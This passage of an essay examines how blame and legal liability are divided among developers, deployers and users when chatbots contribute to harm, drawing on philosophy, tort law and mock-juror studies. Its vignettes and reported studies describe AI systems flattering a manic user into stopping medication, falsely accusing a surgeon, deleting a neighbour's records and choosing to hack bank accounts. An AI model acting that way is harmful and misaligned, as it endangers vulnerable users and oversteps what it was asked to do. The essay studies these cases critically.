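Robert Nozick (1974) similarly argues in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that one person's responsibility for a crime doesn't reduce another's. "Responsibility is not a bucket", he writes. If two people commit a murder together, each may get the full sentence. Some people think that a man who talks someone into a crime isn't responsible for it, because the other person could have refused. Nozick suspects them of assuming that each crime carries a fixed amount of punishment, which the person who commits it uses up. So even if a user who attacks somebody is fully to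 blame, that doesn't reduce the blame of a company whose chatbot encouraged the attack.

Kaiserman disagrees with Zimmerman about cases in which the victim is so unusually tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still fully responsible. He argues that every killing depends partly on circumstances, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and that the other assassin's bullet is just one more circumstance. Kaiserman replies that the other bullet is a cause of the death, while the missing vest is only part of the background, so each assassin only partly caused the death and is less responsible for it. He treats blame separately, and allows that each assassin may deserve as much of it as a lone killer. That seems right, since each one tried to kill the man and thought a single bullet would do it.

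Even Kaiserman's view gives companies no reason to blame one another. He notes that each assassin's responsibility would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. Suppose Ines's app became dangerously flattering only because the developer's training combined with the deployer's instructions. The developer could say that it contributed only part of the flattery, but proving that the deployer was careless would not reduce its responsibility any further.

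The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure. A person's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. If nine managers vote five to four to release an unsafe app, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter is fully responsible. If they vote nine to nothing, four others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each manager is one-fifth responsible. Managers could therefore reduce their responsibility by persuading more colleagues to back a bad decision, which is a good reason to agree with Kaiserman that this measure is an example of the pie fallacy.

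Gunnar Björnsson argues that people can be jointly responsible for a harm their acts together cause, even if none of them controls the harm or knows about the others. Suppose three boat owners each pour solvent into a lake, and any two loads would have killed the fish. None of the owners made a difference alone. Björnsson thinks they are responsible together, although none of them would seem responsible if natural causes had taken the place of the other two. If he is right, what other people do can affect how responsible someone is. But in this case it makes the boat owners more responsible, while a company seeking a smaller share of the blame needs it to make the company less responsible.

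### Why people divide it anyway

The best reason to divide responsibility is to decide how much each party pays. If three parties are each fully to blame for a loss of $100,000 and each pays all of it, the victim receives $300,000. Their shares therefore have to add up to 100% of the loss.

People also divide blame because some contributions are larger than others. The manager who designed a complaint form with no safety category did more harm than the support worker who used it. But we can compare two people's blame without dividing a fixed amount between them, just as we can compare their heights without assuming that one person's height reduces the other's.

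Dividing the blame encourages each party to accuse the others. A company that pays a percentage of the damages saves money whenever it persuades a jury that the user was more at fault, even though this doesn't make the company any less to blame.

### Nozick's formula

Nozick also gives a simple formula for what a wrongdoer deserves:

R = r × H

In the formula R = r × H, H is the seriousness of the harm, r is the person's degree of responsibility for it, from 0 to 1, and R is the punishment they deserve. The formula expresses what theories of deserved punishment imply, and compensation for the victim is counted separately. If R stands for blame, the formula usefully separates the seriousness of the harm from a person's responsibility for it, but it doesn't divide blame between people. Two people who commit a murder together can each have an r of 1, so each deserves the full H, and their blame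 adds up to twice H.

Nozick leaves open whether H is the harm someone did or the harm they intended, and neither measure works well for carelessness. Suppose the loss of the cyclist's leg scores 80 on a scale of 100, and Ines's r is 0.25. If H is the harm done, she scores 20 if she hits the cyclist and nothing for harming others if the road is empty, although she drives in exactly the same way. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and they disagree about whether the difference is fair. If H is the harm intended, Ines and the deployer both score nothing in either case, even though the deployer ignored four letters.

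It makes more sense to count the harm that people could have foreseen. Ines then gets the same score in both endings. The deployer's score goes up because leaving the app unchanged put every manic user at risk, as well as Ines.

H also has to measure a wrong. If it measured only damage, the formula would assign blame to Duff's driver for steering into a parked car to avoid hitting a boy.

Putting a number on r is just as hard, because r combines a person's control, knowledge and contribution, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complained that partial responsibility for outcomes in particular still needed work. An r of 0.25 can therefore mean only that Ines deserves much less blame than a healthy driver would, and it isn't worth arguing over whether the right figure is 0.25 or 0.3.

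### A worked division

Even rough scores are enough to show what happens when someone turns blame into percentages. Suppose Owen's wife died after an operation. A chatbot repeatedly and falsely tells him that her surgeon must have been drunk, and he smashes the windows of the surgeon's car. The developer knew from its tests that the model endorsed accusations like this and released it anyway. The deployer ran only a few checks of its own.

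In one version of the story, the operation was ten years ago and Owen has long since recovered. We give the developer a blame score of 60, the deployer 20 and Owen 20. In the other version, his wife died last week and he has hardly slept since. We decide that his diminished capacity halves his blame, and his score falls to 10. The scores now add up to 90, so we have to rescale them to get percentages:

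| Party | Score if Owen is well | Share | Score if Owen is in acute grief | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 60% | 60 | 66.7% |
| Deployer | 20 | 20% | 20 | 22.2% |
| Owen | 20 | 20% | 10 | 11.1% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 90 | 100% |

The developer's share has gone up by 6.7 percentage points, although it did exactly the same thing in both versions and its score is still 60. If grief had excused Owen completely, the developer's share would be 75%. If a friend with a score of 50 had also urged Owen on, the developer's share would fall from 66.7% to 42.9%. A company with a score of only 1 would have 100% of the blame if nobody else had done anything wrong.

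So the score measures how much blame the developer deserves, and the percentage is useful only for splitting a bill. Suppose the new windows cost $900. If Owen is well, the developer pays $540, and the deployer and Owen pay $180 each. If he is in acute grief, the developer pays $600, the deployer $200 and Owen $100. Someone has to cover what Owen no longer pays, and the surgeon did nothing wrong. The developer might still call it unfair to pay $60 more without having behaved any worse.

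Owen's bill could also stay at $180. As Honoré's examples show, people can owe repairs for things that aren't their fault, so charging Owen the full amount needn't condemn him. Either way of splitting the bill is reasonable, and neither affects how much blame the developer deserves.

### When a user's vulnerability adds to a company's blame

Owen's grief makes the developer more to blame only if it affects how we should judge the developer's own conduct. If the developer's tests had shown that the model was especially likely to inflame bereaved people, releasing it unchanged would have been worse, even though nobody at the company had heard of Owen. If that raises the developer's score from 60 to 80, the shares become 72.7% for the developer, 18.2% for the deployer and 9.1% for Owen. The developer's share is now 12.7 points higher than in the version in which Owen was well, with 6.7 points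 due to Owen's excuse and six to the developer's worse conduct. The developer's higher score also lowers the deployer's share from 22.2% to 18.2%, although the deployer's conduct hasn't changed.

The developer would deserve still more blame if it had exploited bereaved users' vulnerability, for example by finding that they talked longest when the model encouraged their suspicions, then training it to do so more. If the developer neither knew nor should have known that grieving people were at greater risk, their vulnerability does not increase its blame.

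A Los Angeles jury had to answer questions of this kind in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. According to the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that users wouldn't realise this. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, report that Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life. But she only had to prove that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, not that social media was the only cause.

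The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and told Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). The jury then added $3 million in punitive damages, split roughly the same way. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and by mid-July both companies were appealing.

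Dividing the compensation makes sense because K.G.M. should recover her loss only once. But punitive damages punish each company for its own conduct. If YouTube deserved to pay about $900,000 as punishment, it would have deserved that even if Instagram had never existed.

### Splitting a loss of $100,000

Suppose that Ines, having broken her back, sues both companies for a loss of $100,000. A jury that ignores her mania puts 60% of the fault on her, 30% on the deployer and 10% on the developer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the main American rules for turning such percentages into money. Three of them deal with the fault of the person who is suing:

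- Comparative negligence deducts her share, so Ines gets $40,000.
- Comparative negligence with a 50% bar gives nothing to anyone who is at least half at fault, so Ines gets nothing. At 49% she would have received $51,000.
- Contributory negligence gives nothing to anyone who is at fault at all, even by 1%.

Most states use some form of comparative negligence, but Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* reports that a few states and Washington, D.C. keep the older contributory negligence rule.

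Now suppose the jury takes her mania into account and halves her score from 60 to 30. Her share becomes 30 out of 70, or 42.9%. If it excused her completely, her share would be zero. Ines would then receive:

| Rule | Mania ignored (60%) | Blame halved (42.9%) | Fully excused (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | $40,000 | $57,143 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | $0 | $57,143 | $100,000 |
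| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

Under the 50% bar, a judgement about her capacity can determine whether she recovers $57,143 or nothing, because it can move her across that threshold. The bar sensibly aims to stop people who mostly caused their own injuries from recovering damages from someone less at fault. Contributory negligence is much harder to defend, because it lets an ill person's small mistake cancel a company's liability for a serious failure.

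Other rules determine how several defendants split what they owe. Suppose that in the ending where Ines hits the cyclist, the cyclist also loses $100,000 and did nothing wrong. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so Ines owes $60,000, the deployer $30,000 and the developer $10,000. If Ines has no insurance and no money, the cyclist gets $40,000. This problem is common when a defendant has had a manic episode, because mania often leaves people in debt.

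Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $100,000 from any of the three. If the developer pays, it can then try to recover the others' shares from them. If Ines can't pay hers, either the developer or the cyclist has to bear the loss. Making a company that was 10% at fault pay for everything may seem harsh, but the cyclist wasn't at fault at all. A compromise is to divide Ines's unpaid $60,000 between the companies in proportion to their fault, so that the deployer pays $75,000 in total and the developer $25,000.

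Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Under that rule, only Ines, at 60%, would owe the full $100,000, which doesn't help the cyclist because Ines can't pay it. If the law excused Ines completely, the deployer's share would rise from 30% to 75% for that reason alone, and the deployer would owe the full amount.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, based partly on an experiment with mock jurors. They also describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but it covers only discrimination claims over automated decisions.

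Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the moral counterpart, in which a whole group answers for what one or a few members did wrong. If the jury put 5% of the fault on the deployer's support worker for misfiling the letters, the deployer would pay that 5% as well as its own share, but it would be no more to blame.

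The rule doesn't directly cover a chatbot, which isn't a legal person and so can't commit a wrong that its employer would be liable for. It also doesn't usually make parents pay for what their children do. Most American states have separate laws that require parents to pay for damage their children cause deliberately, but generally only up to a limit.

### Users who are ill or very young

Whether an adult like Ines could get her share of the blame reduced for mania depends on the court. American courts generally ignore mental illness when they judge a defendant, as in *Gioia v. Ratner*, but many have taken it into account when the ill person is the one suing. The Restatement (Third) applies the same standard to both. There is a good reason to treat people who sue more generously, though it looks inconsistent. Ignoring a defendant's illness protects the innocent person he injured, but when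 the ill person is suing, it protects a careless company.

Courts may also refuse to count a person's self-harm as fault when the defendant's job was to prevent it. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court took this view of a patient who injured herself in a hospital that knew she was at risk. English courts have considered the person's state of mind. They halved the damages in *Reeves*, where a doctor had found no mental disorder, but made no deduction in *Corr*, where depression had impaired the man's judgement. A large deduction for suicide would probably seem fair only if the company showed that it had no duty to prevent self-harm and that the user could think clearly.

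Children get more protection. Courts usually ask whether a child was as careful as one could expect of someone that age, although American courts may apply the adult standard to an adult activity such as driving. This matters in North Carolina, where Emma lives, because the state still has contributory negligence. If its law applied to her case, Google could avoid liability for negligence by proving that she was even slightly at fault. But North Carolina's courts treat children under 7 as incapable of negligence and presume the same of those aged 7 to 13 unless the evidence shows otherwise. At 13, Emma would benefit from that presumption.

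Even a child who lies to get something dangerous may not be at fault. In *Yachuk v Oliver Blais* (1949), a nine-year-old Canadian boy bought petrol by telling the seller that his mother's car needed it. He was playing with it when it caught fire and burned him badly. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Canada, made the seller pay for the whole injury, because a nine-year-old couldn't be expected to know how dangerous petrol was. The same reasoning would protect a nine-year-old who gives a false age to a companion app. It would protect a 16-year-old less, though few teenagers know how an agreeable chatbot can affect someone who is already unwell.

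If a child harms someone else, the same standard may reduce the child's share to zero. The companies' percentages then rise, as the developer's did in Owen's case, even though the companies are no more to blame.

### Taking the victim as found

Under the law, people who wrongfully injure someone generally owe the full cost of the injury, even if a tougher person would have been hurt less. A company therefore generally couldn't avoid paying for part of the harm to Ines by arguing that most people would have ignored the app's flattery. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. An earlier injury had weakened the classmate's leg, and he lost the use of it. The court held the kicker liable for all of the harm, although he couldn't have foreseen it.

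The rule also covers psychological vulnerability. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was in a car crash that caused her no physical injury, but she began to behave strangely within minutes and was later diagnosed with schizophrenia. She may have been predisposed to it. A federal appeals court decided that she could still recover damages if the crash had triggered the illness, but that the defendants could try to show that she might have developed it anyway. Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychosis that costs a user $100,000 in future earnings, and doctors think there was a 40% chance that he would have fallen ill regardless. A court might award him about $60,000. The deduction would account for the chance that he would have lost those earnings anyway, without implying that he was at fault for being predisposed.

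The rule applies only once someone has done wrong. A company that took every reasonable precaution doesn't become negligent because one user was unusually fragile. The rule also determines only how much compensation is owed. A company that carelessly sets off a manic episode owes the full cost whether or not it knew about the user's bipolar disorder, although it is more to blame if it knew.

So Ines's deployer can't ask for a smaller share of the blame on the grounds that she was bipolar. It can still argue that she should have planned for a relapse while she was well.

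## How people's judgements of blame go wrong

Jurors assigning fault to Ines and the two companies will know that she crashed, that she has bipolar disorder and that the companies are richer than she is. Any of these facts can distort their judgement, and some jurors will want to blame the app itself. Researchers have begun to measure such errors in cases about AI, but seldom with users in a compromised state.

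### What happens to blame that people put on the AI

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts recordings in which she seems to have been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who panics and pays $100,000 without ringing her.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
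- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the friend loses a book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the system some fault in at least one case. Jurors did so in nearly 40% of judgements about the novel and the website, where the system had clearly contributed to the harm, but in 10 to 16% of judgements about the other two cases.

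The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and asked for new percentages that left it out. Three jurors in the novel case had each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Each handled the system's 15% differently.

One way to measure the result is to assume that the company should absorb all 15%, which gives 10% for the victim, 55% for the company and 35% for the user. One of the three jurors chose exactly this split. If the victim or the user ends up with more than this, the researchers say that blame has "leaked" to them. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system (73%). It leaked to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17.

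The stricter measure allows for the rescaling needed when the system is removed. The other shares then add up to only 85%, and scaling them up to 100% gives about 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The second juror chose these figures, so blame leaked on the first measure but not on the stricter one. The third juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company's share fell by ten points when its own product was removed from the list. On a loss of $100,000, comparative negligence would have cost the victim another $15,000. Blame leaked on the stricter measure in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%.

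The 27% figure is the better estimate of how often people judge badly, because a juror who only rescales the percentages hasn't changed their mind about anyone. It may still be too high, because some people give different numbers whenever they answer twice, and no comparison group redid its percentages with the system still on the list.

The experiment also covered only unintended harms, and none of its users had impaired judgement. The closest case was the husband's panic, but he was a victim, and the user and the victim were always different people. Someone who harms themselves after talking to a chatbot is both, so blame shifted to either the user or the victim would fall on the same person.

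### Treating the system as a person

There is little sign that the jurors blamed the AI because they thought of it as human. Jurors who thought the AI systems they use had more self-control or feeling were at most slightly more likely to blame the ones in the stories, and two-thirds of all jurors rated the systems they use as having no capacity for pain or pleasure.

Describing AI in human terms doesn't seem to have much immediate effect on whom people hold responsible for its harms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied 815 Americans. Most of them read articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in plain ones. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings.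 But another group read alarming articles about AI, which changed their opinion of its effect on society and still barely changed how they ranked users and developers. So one reading session may be too short to change how people assign responsibility, and months of using an app that says it has feelings might have more effect.

What the AI does in a story matters much more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with nearly 700 British and American participants. Most versions of the story had an AI system hack bank accounts, and participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. These were the average ratings when only a user and an AI were involved:

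| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hack (misuse) | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack (misalignment) | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI asked for money and the user chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

So participants blamed the AI heavily when it chose the crime, but they blamed a man who made the same choice even more.

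There is therefore good evidence that many people blame AI systems. But the sentence "the app turned her against her sister" leaves out everyone who could have prevented it. Rewriting such sentences with a person or company as the subject corrects this. In Ines's case, the developer trained a model to please its users, and the deployer sold it as a friend and ignored four letters about the results.

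### Blaming the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human closest to an automated system is blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over the system. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human takes much of the blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers.

Carro and Lagnado found nearly the opposite when a developer had failed to carry out proper safety tests and the AI chose to hack. The developer received 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and the user 36. The user had received 50 when the story had no developer. The drop is odd because the user in the new version had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, lowered the user's score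 to 28. This looks like the pie fallacy, even though participants' scores didn't have to add up to 100. But the comparisons are between separate groups, and the later groups were several years older on average, so differences between participants may explain some of the drop.

People seem to focus blame on the nearest human when a human did the work. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service that her clinician had recommended. In some versions she spoke to a helpline worker and in others to an AI assistant, and the response was warm, scripted or uncaring. When the worker was uncaring, participants blamed the worker far more than the clinician or the founder who ran the training. When the AI was uncaring, they made no clear distinction in blame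 between the AI, the clinician and the founder who had developed the AI.

It makes sense to look beyond the AI to its developer when assigning blame, since a developer shapes a model more thoroughly than a trainer shapes an employee. It is less clear why a clinician who only recommended the service should be blamed about as much as the AI.

The evidence for a crumple zone in AI cases is mixed, and the effect probably depends on who else appears in the story. In Ines's case, the person most at risk of unfair blame is the support worker who filed the letters. A good check is whether a careful person in the same job would have done better.

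### Blaming the victim

When users harm only themselves, they are both the victim and the human closest to the harm. Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient was to blame, because the subject was sensitive, but some participants raised her responsibility anyway, in 23.9% of explanations when the response had been warm and 4% when it had been uncaring. Some may have meant only that she caused the injury. It is also reasonable to find less fault with a service that treated her well. But it is a mistake to conclude that she must be to blame because nobody else was, since she may have been too distressed to deserve blame.

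Expecting users to recognise when a chatbot is manipulating them is another form of victim-blaming. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers showed manipulative chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Six held the user responsible in a case of excessive flattery, and one participant complained that users "just blindly trust" the system. Yet only about half the participants recognised the flattery as manipulative, even though the researchers had asked them to look for manipulation.

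Another reply in that study praised a user for stopping their medication, much as Ines's app did. One participant found the reply heart-warming and felt deceived only after reading a more responsible answer. If people in a calm interview can miss the danger, it is unfair to expect a woman in a manic episode to notice it.

Anyone considering whether to blame a user for believing a reply can first show it to several healthy people without telling them what happened next. If many of them see nothing wrong with it, the user's trust is poor evidence of fault. There is still very little direct evidence on how people blame ill users, and a sample of 34 young adults does little to change that.

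### Taking a diagnosis for incapacity

None of these experiments compared a user who had a diagnosis with one who didn't, so they can't show how often people treat the diagnosis itself as proof of incapacity. Overlooking real incapacity may be just as common a mistake. Appelbaum reported that even hospital teams often miss it, and Ines's fluent messages could easily mislead a juror into assuming capacity.

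A diagnosis can also distort the verdict in either direction. One juror might say that Ines can't be blamed for anything because she is bipolar, without asking what she could still understand and control. Another might say that the app made no difference because she is bipolar and would have crashed anyway. That juror hasn't asked what the app contributed.

One safeguard is to delete the user's diagnosis from the case notes and say only that she slept two or three hours a night for nine days, believed in investors who didn't exist, and could still plan a route. If the argument for blaming her less is as strong as before, it rests on the abilities she had lost and not on a label. The diagnosis should stay in the notes used to judge the deployer, because she had disclosed it to the app.

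### Judging with hindsight

Hindsight bias is the best documented of these errors. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it, and researchers have observed it across age groups and cultures and in legal decisions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes three forms: misremembering what one predicted, thinking the outcome was inevitable, and thinking it was easy to foresee. The second can distort judgements about cause, because if a crash seems inevitable, the app seems to have played no part in it. The third makes everyone who failed to prevent the crash look careless.

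People also judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people investigate healthcare accidents, found that they held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, although they didn't rate those accidents as more avoidable.

Blaming someone more because the outcome was bad isn't automatically a mistake, since moral luck is disputed. But *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* found that the outcome affected blame about half as much when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky version than when different people judged each. If people give up half of the difference once they see the two cases together, that half is hard to defend.

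To someone who knows that Ines crashed, the four letters look like unmistakable warnings, and stopping her tablets looks like the first step towards the crash. Investigators could correct for this by asking people who don't know about the crash to read the letters and her chat log up to the ninth night. They should mix in similar letters and logs from users who came to no harm, because anyone who receives a single log from an investigator will guess that something went wrong. If most readers would have acted on the letters, it is fair to say the deployer's staff should have too.

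Someone who already knows the outcome can't take that test. They can still score how much Ines and the companies are to blame in both endings, the empty road and the cyclist, and try to justify any difference between the scores.

### Blaming the richest party

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the psychologist Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. They report that her research did not support the complaint, sometimes made by companies, that juries simply blame whoever can afford to pay. Jurors' prejudices may therefore harm an injured user's case as much as a company's.

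The last stage of the mock-jury experiment bears on this indirectly. The researchers taught the jurors rules for converting fault into money, and a calculator showed what each party would owe as the jurors adjusted their percentages. Some rules had a threshold, such as the 50% bar. Jurors who learned such a rule moved a party across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned rules without a threshold.

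The few jurors who moved a company's fault across the liability threshold rarely mentioned money. One raised it from 10% to 51%, just enough to make the company liable for the user's share as well, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though there was no such promise in the case. The researchers never told jurors who was rich, so the experiment can't show whether jurors blame wealthy parties more. It suggests that jurors who adjust fault to produce a payment may not admit it, perhaps even to themselves.

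Wealth can also be a proper reason to expect more care, because a large company can easily pay someone to check complaints for signs of danger. To distinguish this reason from a wish to see the victim compensated, suppose that Ines's deployer had the same staff and budget all year but went bankrupt the day after the crash. Anyone who now blames it less was judging its ability to pay.
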